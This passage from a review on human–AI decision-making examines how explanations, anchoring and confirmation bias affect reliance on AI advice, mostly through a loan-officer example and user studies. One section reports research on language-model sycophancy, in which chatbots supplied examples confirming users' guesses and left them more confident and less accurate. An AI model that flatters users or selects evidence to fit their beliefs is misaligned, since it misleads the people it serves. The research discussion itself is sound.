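No experiment described here meets all of these conditions, but the one in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) comes closer than most. It examined whether explanations change how people think about the world once they no longer have the AI system.

In their first study, 607 people recruited online played investors. An investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower, who either repaid (leaving the investor with 20) or kept everything. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's prediction, then decided about the first 10 borrowers again without help. Half of the participants also saw a bar for each trait, made with LIME, an attribution method whose charts look much like SHAP's. The table shows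 how often participants made the choice that paid more.

| Stage | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With AI help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After AI help | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The explanations made people's decisions worse, and the harm lasted. Participants had already suspected that highly competitive borrowers would not repay, and the bars in the explanations also showed competitiveness counting against a borrower. In the last stage, participants gave this trait 149% more weight than at the start. They had also relied heavily on agreeableness, but the bars showed it as having little influence. Participants gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen, then relied heavily on it again afterwards.

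Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but people may simply remember the chart's long bars better than its short ones. Competitiveness and patience had the longest bars because they influenced the predictions most, while agreeableness had almost no influence.

The poor decisions can be traced more definitely to double counting. When the system predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, people who saw explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so anyone who marked the borrower down for it counted it twice. A loan officer could make the same mistake with the income bar.

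The second study measured beliefs directly. The participants, 153 German property experts, used sliders to show how much they thought location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or took off an apartment's price per square metre. They then estimated the prices of eight apartments with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values, and set the sliders again. Beliefs changed by about €166 on average without help, €165 with predictions and €299 with explanations. Bauer and colleagues describe each new belief as a weighted average:

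new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

If an expert thought a balcony added €400, the SHAP value was €800 and *a* was 0.75, the new belief would be €500. The explanation had about 50% more influence when it had the same sign as the expert's old belief than when it had the opposite sign. This difference disappeared for beliefs that the experts held with little confidence.

According to Bauer and colleagues, rational people would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them, but that is true only if they are certain how reliable it is. If they are unsure, they can reasonably doubt an explanation that contradicts what they believe. The role of confidence also fits this rational account, because experts with no firm opinion wouldn't be surprised by an explanation either way and so would learn nothing from it about the method's reliability. The researchers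 asked about trust in the system only after people had seen the explanations, which is too late to distinguish rational doubt from bias. The study is good evidence that explanations change experts' beliefs unevenly, but weaker evidence that this is irrational.

The same doubt applies to Bashkirova and Krpan's 2024 study of psychologists, which *Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) cites as evidence of confirmation bias in expert use of AI. The psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. If psychologists judge such cases well, a recommendation that agrees with them is more likely to be right, so trusting it more may be rational. Even then, there is a practical problem, because a second opinion is most valuable when it differs from the first.

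### First impressions of a system

People also form beliefs about the AI system itself, and may form them early. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether early successes or early errors have a lasting effect on a user's impression. Students checked whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Four rules concerned things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and four concerned things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Everyone got the same rules, but some saw the tool's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of the 110 people in the analysis also got explanations, including the video segments behind each result.

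Participants who saw the tool's strengths first made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first later underestimated how well the tool recognised things like carrots, although they had seen these successes more recently. Order explained about 6% of the variation in each case (partial η² of 0.058 and 0.056).

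Explanations did not remove either effect. They also didn't help people predict what the tool would find in a given picture. People were correct 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, where guessing would give 50%. But explanations made people more confident in their predictions.

Larger experiments have since found much smaller order effects. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), asked 713 people to correct an invented AI system that drew boxes around faces in blurred photographs. Participants had six seconds to confirm each box or move it. In the first experiment, the system got 60% of 40 pictures right for everyone, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third.

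The accuracy of people's corrections was almost the same in all three groups (76%, 76% and 75%), and so was their trust. The order of the errors had a clear effect only when the system's box was wrong and the picture was difficult. In those cases, people who had seen most of the errors early drew boxes that overlapped with the system's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, people believed that the system had been updated between two sessions, and its earlier performance had no effect on how much they agreed with it afterwards.

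The two sets of results may be compatible. In the face task, everyone looked at every picture, so an early impression could change only how people judged the pictures. In the kitchen task, people decided how many videos to open, so a good first impression could also lead them to check less. If this explanation is right, first impressions cause harm mainly by influencing what people choose to check. A lender would then have more reason to worry about officers who choose which files to recheck than about officers who must review every file.

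### Anchoring on AI advice

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put anchoring and confirmation bias into one formula by adding exponents to Bayes' rule:

new odds = (data ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (old odds)^γ

The data ratio is the likelihood ratio of the facts about the case, and the AI ratio is the likelihood ratio of the system's output. An unbiased person has exponents of 1. In this model, anchoring on the AI system means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1. The table applies the formula to the officer who is 80% sure and sees an AI output with a ratio of 1/3, with no new facts.

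| Officer | Calculation | Final confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 4 × 1/3 | 57% |
| Anchored on the AI output (β = 2) | 4 × (1/3)² | 31% |
| Attached to the old belief (γ = 2) | 4² × 1/3 | 84% |

The last officer becomes more confident after reading evidence against the belief. Under the formula, an officer who ends at 73% may have given the AI output too little weight (β = 0.37) or the old belief too much (γ = 1.5), and a single answer cannot show which. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the strength of the AI evidence and see how the answers change.

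Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI system, and did not estimate these exponents. They also tested a standard theory of why anchoring occurs, which is that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. If this is right, giving people more time should reduce anchoring.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told them that the AI system was 85% accurate and chose the practice examples to match. In the main part, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions, which lowered the accuracy to 58%. People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The evidence for this trend is modest, since the 95% confidence interval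 for the increase per second runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

The second experiment, with 479 people, gave more time to cases where the AI system was less confident. The system had three fewer facts about each student than the participants. When the system was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its prediction were right only 36% to 38% of the time, or 43.8% if they also saw a label saying its confidence was low. Nobody saw the label without the adjusted times, so the experiment can't show the label's effect by itself. Across all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%, because the advice helped about as much when it was right as it hurt when it was wrong.

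Collins objects that following advice from a system described as 85% accurate is not a bias. The arithmetic supports this. Advice that accurate has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, so someone who is 80% sure that a student will pass should drop to 41% when the system predicts a failure, and switch. The participants made mistakes mainly because the researchers had deceived them about the system's accuracy, which was actually 58%. If they had known this, they should have dropped only to 74% and kept their prediction.

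Disagreement with wrong advice is also hard to interpret, because people may have adjusted slowly from an anchor or may have had enough time to find a reason to disagree. A cleaner test would compare people who see the advice before forming a judgement with people who see it afterwards. Both groups end up with the same information, so any difference in their answers would come from the order, which would not affect an unbiased person.

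### How a conversation can circle back

Unlike a chart, a chatbot's answer can vary with what the officer believes, because it depends on the question, which may reveal the belief. Suppose the officer asks the lender's assistant, "Isn't a family that size a risk on this income?" The assistant lists the costs of raising children. The officer then asks how much those costs add to the risk, which assumes that they add some. After two answers the officer is more confident that the family size raises the risk, although in this model the three dependents lowered it and neither answer came from the model.

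People do this to each other as well. Nickerson describes experiments in which participants tried to find out whether someone was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions that an extrovert would answer with yes, and the people they questioned tended to go along with the assumption in the question. The interviewers' own questions thus produced the support they found for their belief.

Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or telling them what they want to hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that this can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, if the assistant picks examples that fit the user's guess and the user takes them for a fair sample.

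Wason's task can illustrate the argument. Suppose a user gives a 20% chance to the rule "three even numbers in ascending order" and an 80% chance to "any three numbers in ascending order". About one in eight ascending triplets consists entirely of even numbers. If the user believes the examples are random, each all-even triplet multiplies the odds of the narrower rule by about 8, and three of them raise the user's confidence in it from 20% to 99%. But if the assistant chose them because the user had mentioned even numbers, they would have appeared under either rule, and that confidence should have stayed at 20%.

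People in the study then looked for a rule with the help of chatbots. A chatbot with no special instructions made them less likely to discover the rule and more confident in their guesses, as did one told to supply confirming examples. People who were shown a random sequence saw numbers that fitted the true rule but not their expectations. This is strong evidence that the selection of examples caused the harm, which occurred even when the chatbot had not been told to flatter anyone. However, a number rule is artificial, and people may be more critical of answers about their own work.

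Research on opinions has found similar effects. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found in 2024 that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched for information with a language model than with an ordinary search engine, and that this bias was stronger when the model's answers agreed with their opinion. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI makes attitudes more extreme and increases overconfidence.

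Von Felten gives an example of wording that could start such a loop. When asked whether the political right was destroying democracy, a version of GPT-4 listed actions that critics object to before giving the other side. When the question was about the left, its response was mostly a request to clarify what the user meant. The example has only one answer to each question, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how common it is.

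A loop can also form when the system has no information about the user's opinions. Von Felten describes an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which people's judgements became more biased after they saw pictures from an image generator that showed too many white men as financial managers. The same research suggests that accurate AI advice can improve people's judgement.

### Judging before seeing the advice

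The obvious remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the AI system's recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reports on experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested this and two other ways of making people think. The three methods slightly reduced overreliance, mostly by helping people disregard wrong recommendations. They did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least.

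Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice may replace anchoring with confirmation bias. Nickerson concludes that once people have taken a position, they mainly try to defend it. A loan officer who has typed "approve" may look for reasons to dismiss a warning, much as participants in the Eurovision experiment may have stuck to their first guesses. Still, a lender that records first judgements can see which officers never change their minds.

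Asking people to argue against themselves addresses the second bias more directly. In the studies Nickerson reviews, people could usually give reasons for the other side when asked, but seldom did so unprompted. In some experiments, giving reasons against their own answers reduced their overconfidence but didn't remove it.

In a conversation, the easiest precaution is for users to keep their beliefs out of their questions. The officer could ask how the number of dependents affected the prediction, instead of asking whether a large family is a risk. Designers could also have the assistant choose examples without regard to the user's guess, as in the random sequence. Neither method depends on the user noticing that an answer is too agreeable.

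### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. He compares two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Most AI decision aids resemble Bluster, even when they provide explanations, because the explanation only supports the recommendation.

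In the loan case, the officer would pick an option and see the evidence for and against it, perhaps the good credit history on one side and the modest income on the other, and could then do the same for the other option. The screen would not start with a recommendation to refuse. Miller argues that this removes the recommendation that people fixate on and fits how experts work, since they form a few likely hypotheses by intuition and then test them.

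When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This preference is weak evidence of which friend leads to better decisions, and people do not always like balance when they are given it. Nickerson cites research in which many people rated one-sided arguments better than two-sided ones.

The proposal deals with anchoring better than with confirmation bias. An officer who controls which options to examine can still look up only the favourite and dismiss the evidence against it. Showing both options by default would make selective search harder, but it would not make it harder to weigh the evidence unequally. If the evidence comes from attributions, officers can also misread it in the usual ways.

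*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a tool of this kind with one that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People made more accurate decisions with the new tool and relied less on wrong advice, though they also ignored good advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations. That problem would grow with the AI system's accuracy, because withholding a recommendation that is nearly always right deprives people of useful information.

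Miller himself recommends the approach only for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider. That excludes the officer who has thirty files waiting and earns a bonus for closing them.

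## Overtrust, undertrust and how to measure them

A manager who counts only how often officers follow a system's recommendations cannot tell whether they trust it. An officer with thirty files waiting may follow a recommendation without believing it, because checking takes too long. Another officer with more time may believe every recommendation, and be right to, because the system rarely makes mistakes.

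### From belief to action

An explanation can change what someone believes about a case or a system without changing their decision. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve a loan and the system recommends refusal. If the explanation raises the officer's confidence in refusal from 30% to 45%, the officer still approves the loan and the lender sees no effect. A smaller increase, from 45% to 55%, would lead the officer to refuse the loan.

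People also compare the system with themselves. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites research from 1994 in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own ability.

Trust ratings are only a rough guide to behaviour. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a dermatology study in which trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. It also reviews a study in which radiologists rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway.

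*Overtrust* means believing that a system is more reliable than it is, while *overreliance* means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, an officer thinks it is right 80% of the time, and the officer alone would be right 70% of the time. The officer undertrusts the system, but if nothing on the screen distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones, the officer still does best by accepting them all, including the 10% that are wrong. Researchers would count accepting the wrong ones as overreliance, although the officer could not have avoided those errors without better information.

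### Why agreement does not show overtrust

Suppose the lender's system gives the right recommendation for 90 of 100 applications, and two officers, Ana and Ben, each agree with it 90 times. Ana accepts all 90 right recommendations and rejects the ten wrong ones. Ben accepts 80 right ones and all ten wrong ones. Their agreement rates are identical, but Ana makes no mistakes and Ben makes 20.

Even Ben's ten wrong acceptances do not prove that the system misled him, because he might have made the same mistakes alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers increasingly deal with this problem by asking for a decision before they show the advice. They can then calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

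relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose Ben first judged six of the ten misleading cases correctly, then switched to the system's wrong answer on all six. His relative self-reliance is 0 out of 6. The calculation excludes the other four cases because he and the system made the same mistake independently.

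Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure. Asking people to decide first can reduce overreliance, so the procedure may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw the AI system's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Two-step experiments may therefore underestimate overreliance in workplaces where people see the recommendation from the start.

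### Measuring discernment and readiness to agree

If participants see the advice straight away, researchers can still compare how they respond to right and wrong advice:

H = right answers accepted / all right answers

F = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

H is the acceptance of right advice and F is the acceptance of wrong advice. An ideal user would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%. A third measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

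false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the share of the system's answers that are right. False trust depends heavily on p. If people accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, false trust is 40% when the system is right half the time, but only about 7% when it is right 90% of the time. People behave the same way in both cases, so a false-trust rate from an experiment with many planted errors is weak evidence of the rate in an ordinary workplace.

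Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates the ability to tell right from wrong answers from a general readiness to accept them:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong answers equally often, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting.

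For example, suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 69% to 84% and acceptance of wrong advice from 31% to 50%. Sensitivity stays at about 1, while c moves from 0 to about −0.5. The explanation has made people more likely to accept advice, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. "Bias" in this sense means only a tendency to accept or reject advice, and a tendency to accept is sensible when a system is usually right.

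### An experiment with reasons for and against

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested explanations on people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. The participants were 125 high-school graduates, and the problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct, earning a $0.25 bonus for every correct judgement.

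The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with one addition, which was either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be right and why it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the same as H. Because half of the answers were right, these two numbers are enough to find F:

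F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

With the one-sided explanation, precision was 56.2% and recall 75.0%, so F = 75.0 × 43.8 / 56.2, or about 58%. The table lists F for every group, calculated the same way, along with the two measures from signal detection.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 47% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
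| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 45% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 44% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 42% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 41% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5. The two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6. People who saw the two-sided explanation were about as willing to accept an answer as those who saw no explanation, while those who saw the one-sided explanation or the full trace were more willing.

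In the study, showing people a reasoning trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. In a second set of figures in the paper, which differs slightly, acceptance of wrong answers did not rise (54.0% with the trace and 54.2% without). People's sensitivity to whether an answer was right was at least as high with traces as with two-sided explanations, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. These results do not support the researchers' conclusions that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

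The group that saw only the answer had the highest rate of false trust, so every type of explanation lowered it. Palod and colleagues attribute that group's high rate to its limited knowledge of the subjects. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known about as little.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so its standard error is about 5 points even if every judgement was independent. The increases of 14 and 15 points in acceptance of right answers are just large enough to suggest a real effect. The changes for wrong answers, including the benefit of two-sided explanations, are small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers give no significance tests with these figures.

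Which explanation is best also depends on how accurate the system is. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table, one-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements than two-sided ones whenever the system was right more than about 61% of the time. Reasoning traces would beat two-sided explanations if the system was right more than about half the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate system, but the ranking in this experiment reflects both the quality of the explanations and the system's many wrong answers.

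After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the traces, although only the traces came from the process that produced the answer. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often when they called it helpful (56% compared with 67%). The researchers take this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at finding errors. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

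### A sign of competence or a cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether it was right or wrong. One account of such results is that people take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, so they accept its answer without using the explanation to check it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In simplified form, a person checks when

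chance of catching an error × value of correcting it > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check would reveal every error, and correcting one is worth €50 to the officer. A check is then worth €5 on average. If it takes twenty minutes and the officer values that time at €8, they will skip it. An explanation that shortens the check to five minutes, or €2, makes it worthwhile. Fok and Weld make the related argument in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer.

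The two accounts make different predictions.

| Change | If explanations signal competence | If people weigh the cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an explanation that is hard to check | People accept more wrong answers | Little change |
| Making errors in the explanation easier to see | Little change, if people do not read it closely | People accept fewer wrong answers |
| Paying more for correct decisions | No clear prediction | People accept fewer wrong answers |

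Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the cost account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI gave only its answer, and in others it also highlighted a path to the exit. When the answer was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could discover the error.

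In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more work, it reduced overreliance (model coefficient 1.74, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). The coefficient and its interval show the direction and certainty of the effect but don't convert directly into percentage points.

Another experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information but were harder to check. People accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the highlights. An additional analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. This counts against the competence account, which predicts that written directions increase overreliance.

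The researchers then coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in this condition accepted a wrong answer, but the group had only 15 people. Overreliance also fell when the researchers raised the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents (coefficient 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46).

The bonus is the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because it changed only the payoff. The blue line is weaker evidence, because it made the error visible even to people who did not intend to check. The study was also unlikely to support the competence account, because the researchers tried to limit the influence of trust. They called the answers "suggestions", avoided human-like language, and gave no feedback during the main task. Participants also had some idea of the system's reliability, because they had practised with it and learned which of its answers were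 right. Users may infer more about a system's competence from an explanation when they know nothing else about the system.

Unlike most AI explanations, a path through a maze also proves or disproves the answer. A SHAP chart can describe the model perfectly without showing whether the applicant will repay. The officer may have to call an employer or read a payslip to find out, and the chart makes neither task quicker. The theory that explanations help by reducing the effort of checking therefore predicts little benefit from attribution charts in such cases, however clear they are.

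Neither account explains every result. Kim and colleagues found that explanations of factual answers raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as the competence account predicts. But the reasoning traces in the exam experiment mostly raised acceptance of right answers, even though participants could rarely check a whole solution. Perhaps they could follow enough steps to notice whether the argument was coherent. People might also use both strategies, checking what they easily can and treating the rest as a sign of competence.

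### Trust and responsibility as hidden effects

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* did not focus on trust. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and whether participants felt that the AI system shared responsibility for the result. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants decided alone, saw the AI system's answer, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw a SHAP chart. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right about only six of the twelve cars.

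The explanations made the system seem more transparent (a path coefficient of 0.19). People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility, and both beliefs were associated with switching more often from a right answer to a wrong one. After controlling for these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches (−0.26). Overall, it was still associated with more of them (0.17), because the indirect paths through the two beliefs outweighed the direct one. Perceived transparency also had a total association of 0.17 with correcting wrong first answers, but no association after controlling for the two beliefs.

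The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it first appears. Only the presence of the chart was randomized, so the links between transparency, trust, responsibility and switching are correlations. People who liked the system for some other reason could have rated it as transparent, competent and responsible, and also followed it more often. The direct comparison found a correlation of only 0.105 between seeing a chart and switching to wrong answers, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The experiment supports the idea that trust can cancel out the benefits of an explanation, but it does not show that adding SHAP charts made people's decisions worse.

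Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but a study of a recruitment dashboard, described by Romeo and Conti, gives a reason to doubt that this would work. In that study, emphasising people's responsibility had no significant effect, while telling them about possible AI errors made them check more.

### What the reviews find

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated advice over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts the advice. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of this bias, with a total of 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce the bias.

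Wrong AI advice can reduce accuracy with or without an explanation. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among even the most experienced. In another mammogram study, heat maps improved accuracy when the AI suggestion was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, though the groups did not differ significantly overall.

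Some studies in the review found no general deference to AI. In a study of employment decisions in the Netherlands, people were more inclined to act on a teacher's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. They followed the AI's advice selectively, when it matched a stereotype. A single acceptance rate for all teachers would not have shown this difference.

The review excluded conference papers, a serious gap because much of the field's best work appears at conferences. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard et al., 2026) included them and analysed 107 papers on user experiments. The results varied with the type of explanation. Explanations of why a system reached its answer had a positive effect in some experiments and none in others. Counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople in one study, but in another they required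 more mental effort than examples of similar cases. Showing people a model's inner workings did not help them find its errors, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

Many of the experiments in that review measured error detection by the share of wrong answers people rejected (1 − F). On its own, this measure cannot distinguish a good checker from someone who rejects everything. The review also has little evidence on combined effects, because only two of its papers tested explanations together.

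Raees and Papangelis grouped remedies by their effect on appropriate reliance. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, improved it, as did second opinions. Explanations based on examples or features and displays of the system's uncertainty had no effect. Each finding rests on only a few experiments. Of the 22 experiments in total, 20 recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a working one.

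These reviews describe results or count studies, so they cannot give an average effect. That takes a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of many studies. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* cites a 2023 meta-analysis that found that people's expertise and personality predict how much they trust AI. But that meta-analysis was about trust, so it does not show whether explanations help people rely on AI at the right times.

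### When people reject good advice

Rejecting correct advice (*underreliance*) can do as much harm as accepting incorrect advice (*overreliance*), but researchers measure it less often. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance.

One cause of undertrust is a system's first error, which can damage trust considerably, especially among experts who already have a way of working they believe in. Romeo and Conti link this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad experiences more weight than good ones. A loan officer who once saw the system refuse a reliable customer may remember that case better than fifty good recommendations. However, the officer is not necessarily biased if the failure revealed a fault that affects many other cases.

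In one study, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. A short training course might therefore replace undertrust with overtrust.

Explanations can cause underreliance by revealing something odd. An officer who sees the −7 for three dependents may reject a correct prediction because the reason seems backwards. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study in which explanations of how a system worked made people doubt that it was consistent. An explanation that exposes a real fault should reduce trust, so lower trust after an explanation is not necessarily a failure.

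Overload can lead to overtrust or undertrust. Complex explanations take up attention that people need for the decision, and Romeo and Conti mostly connect the resulting strain with overreliance, because tired people stop checking. But people can also respond by rejecting the advice. Wang and colleagues found that argument graphs made people reject more of the correct answers to visual puzzles. Participants also found the puzzles more tiring with the graphs. Which error an overloaded officer makes may depend on how the screen is designed. If accepting the recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason, overload will probably lead to acceptance.

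Reducing overreliance can increase underreliance enough to make decisions worse. Suppose officers use a system that is right about 900 of 1,000 applications, and a warning lowers their acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 40% and of right ones from 95% to 90%. They avoid 20 errors but reject another 45 right recommendations. If they can only approve or refuse an application, each of those 45 rejections is an error, so the warning causes a net increase of 25 errors. It could still be worthwhile if the 20 avoided errors were much more harmful than the 45 new ones.

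A better aim is to make people suspicious of particular mistakes but not of everything. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* suggests treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes for this reason. An officer can expect the system to be right about most applications and still watch for outdated incomes. A questionnaire with one scale from distrust to trust would miss this combination. According to the survey, psychologists have done little to test the distinction, so it is more useful as a design idea than as an established fact.

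### Repairs and their costs

Cognitive forcing has the longest record of the proposed remedies. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation but develop general rules about when to follow the system. To interrupt this, they made participants decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations.

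Later accounts of the experiment disagree about whether forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. Romeo and Conti report that when the AI system was right, people did about equally well with forcing and with ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that forcing did reduce reliance on correct advice, which would explain why it did not significantly improve people's overall performance. If forcing mainly makes people more reluctant to agree, it changes their response criterion (c) without improving their sensitivity (d′), and it would do more harm than good with a very accurate system.

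The forcing designs have other, clearer drawbacks. Participants were less satisfied with them, and *To Trust or to Think* also found that the benefits depended on how much people enjoyed thinking hard. The people who most need a prompt to think may therefore gain the least from it. A lender would also lose time, because its officers would have to judge every file, even the easy ones, before seeing the recommendation.

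A *partial explanation* is a milder form of forcing that leaves part of the reasoning for the user to complete. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested it in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each suggested solution came with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. Their paper, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. The effect varied with how difficult the task was and how much people enjoyed thinking.

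This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the cost account, in which leaving out steps should make an answer harder to check and so increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it harder to rely on the system, but people given a partial explanation can still accept the answer at once. The missing steps may instead prompt people to think about the problem, or make the system look less competent. A study could separate these possibilities by comparing a partial explanation with a complete one that begins with a warning about the system's errors.

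Two-sided explanations are easier to add, because a language model can write both sides. In the exam experiment, people who saw them accepted 47% of wrong answers, compared with 58% for people who saw one-sided explanations, but they also accepted 7 percentage points fewer right answers. Weak objections could also be a problem. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, the model listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting a factor of ½, but the solution contained none of them. A model can write such objections to any answer, so a reader who takes them seriously will doubt both right and wrong answers.

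For a loan, the reasons against a refusal should therefore come from the applicant's file. "The employer's letter gives a higher income than the database" gives the officer something to check, while "the income might be out of date" applies to every applicant. Unlike a waiting period or a general warning, a good objection of this kind makes checking easier as well as prompting it.

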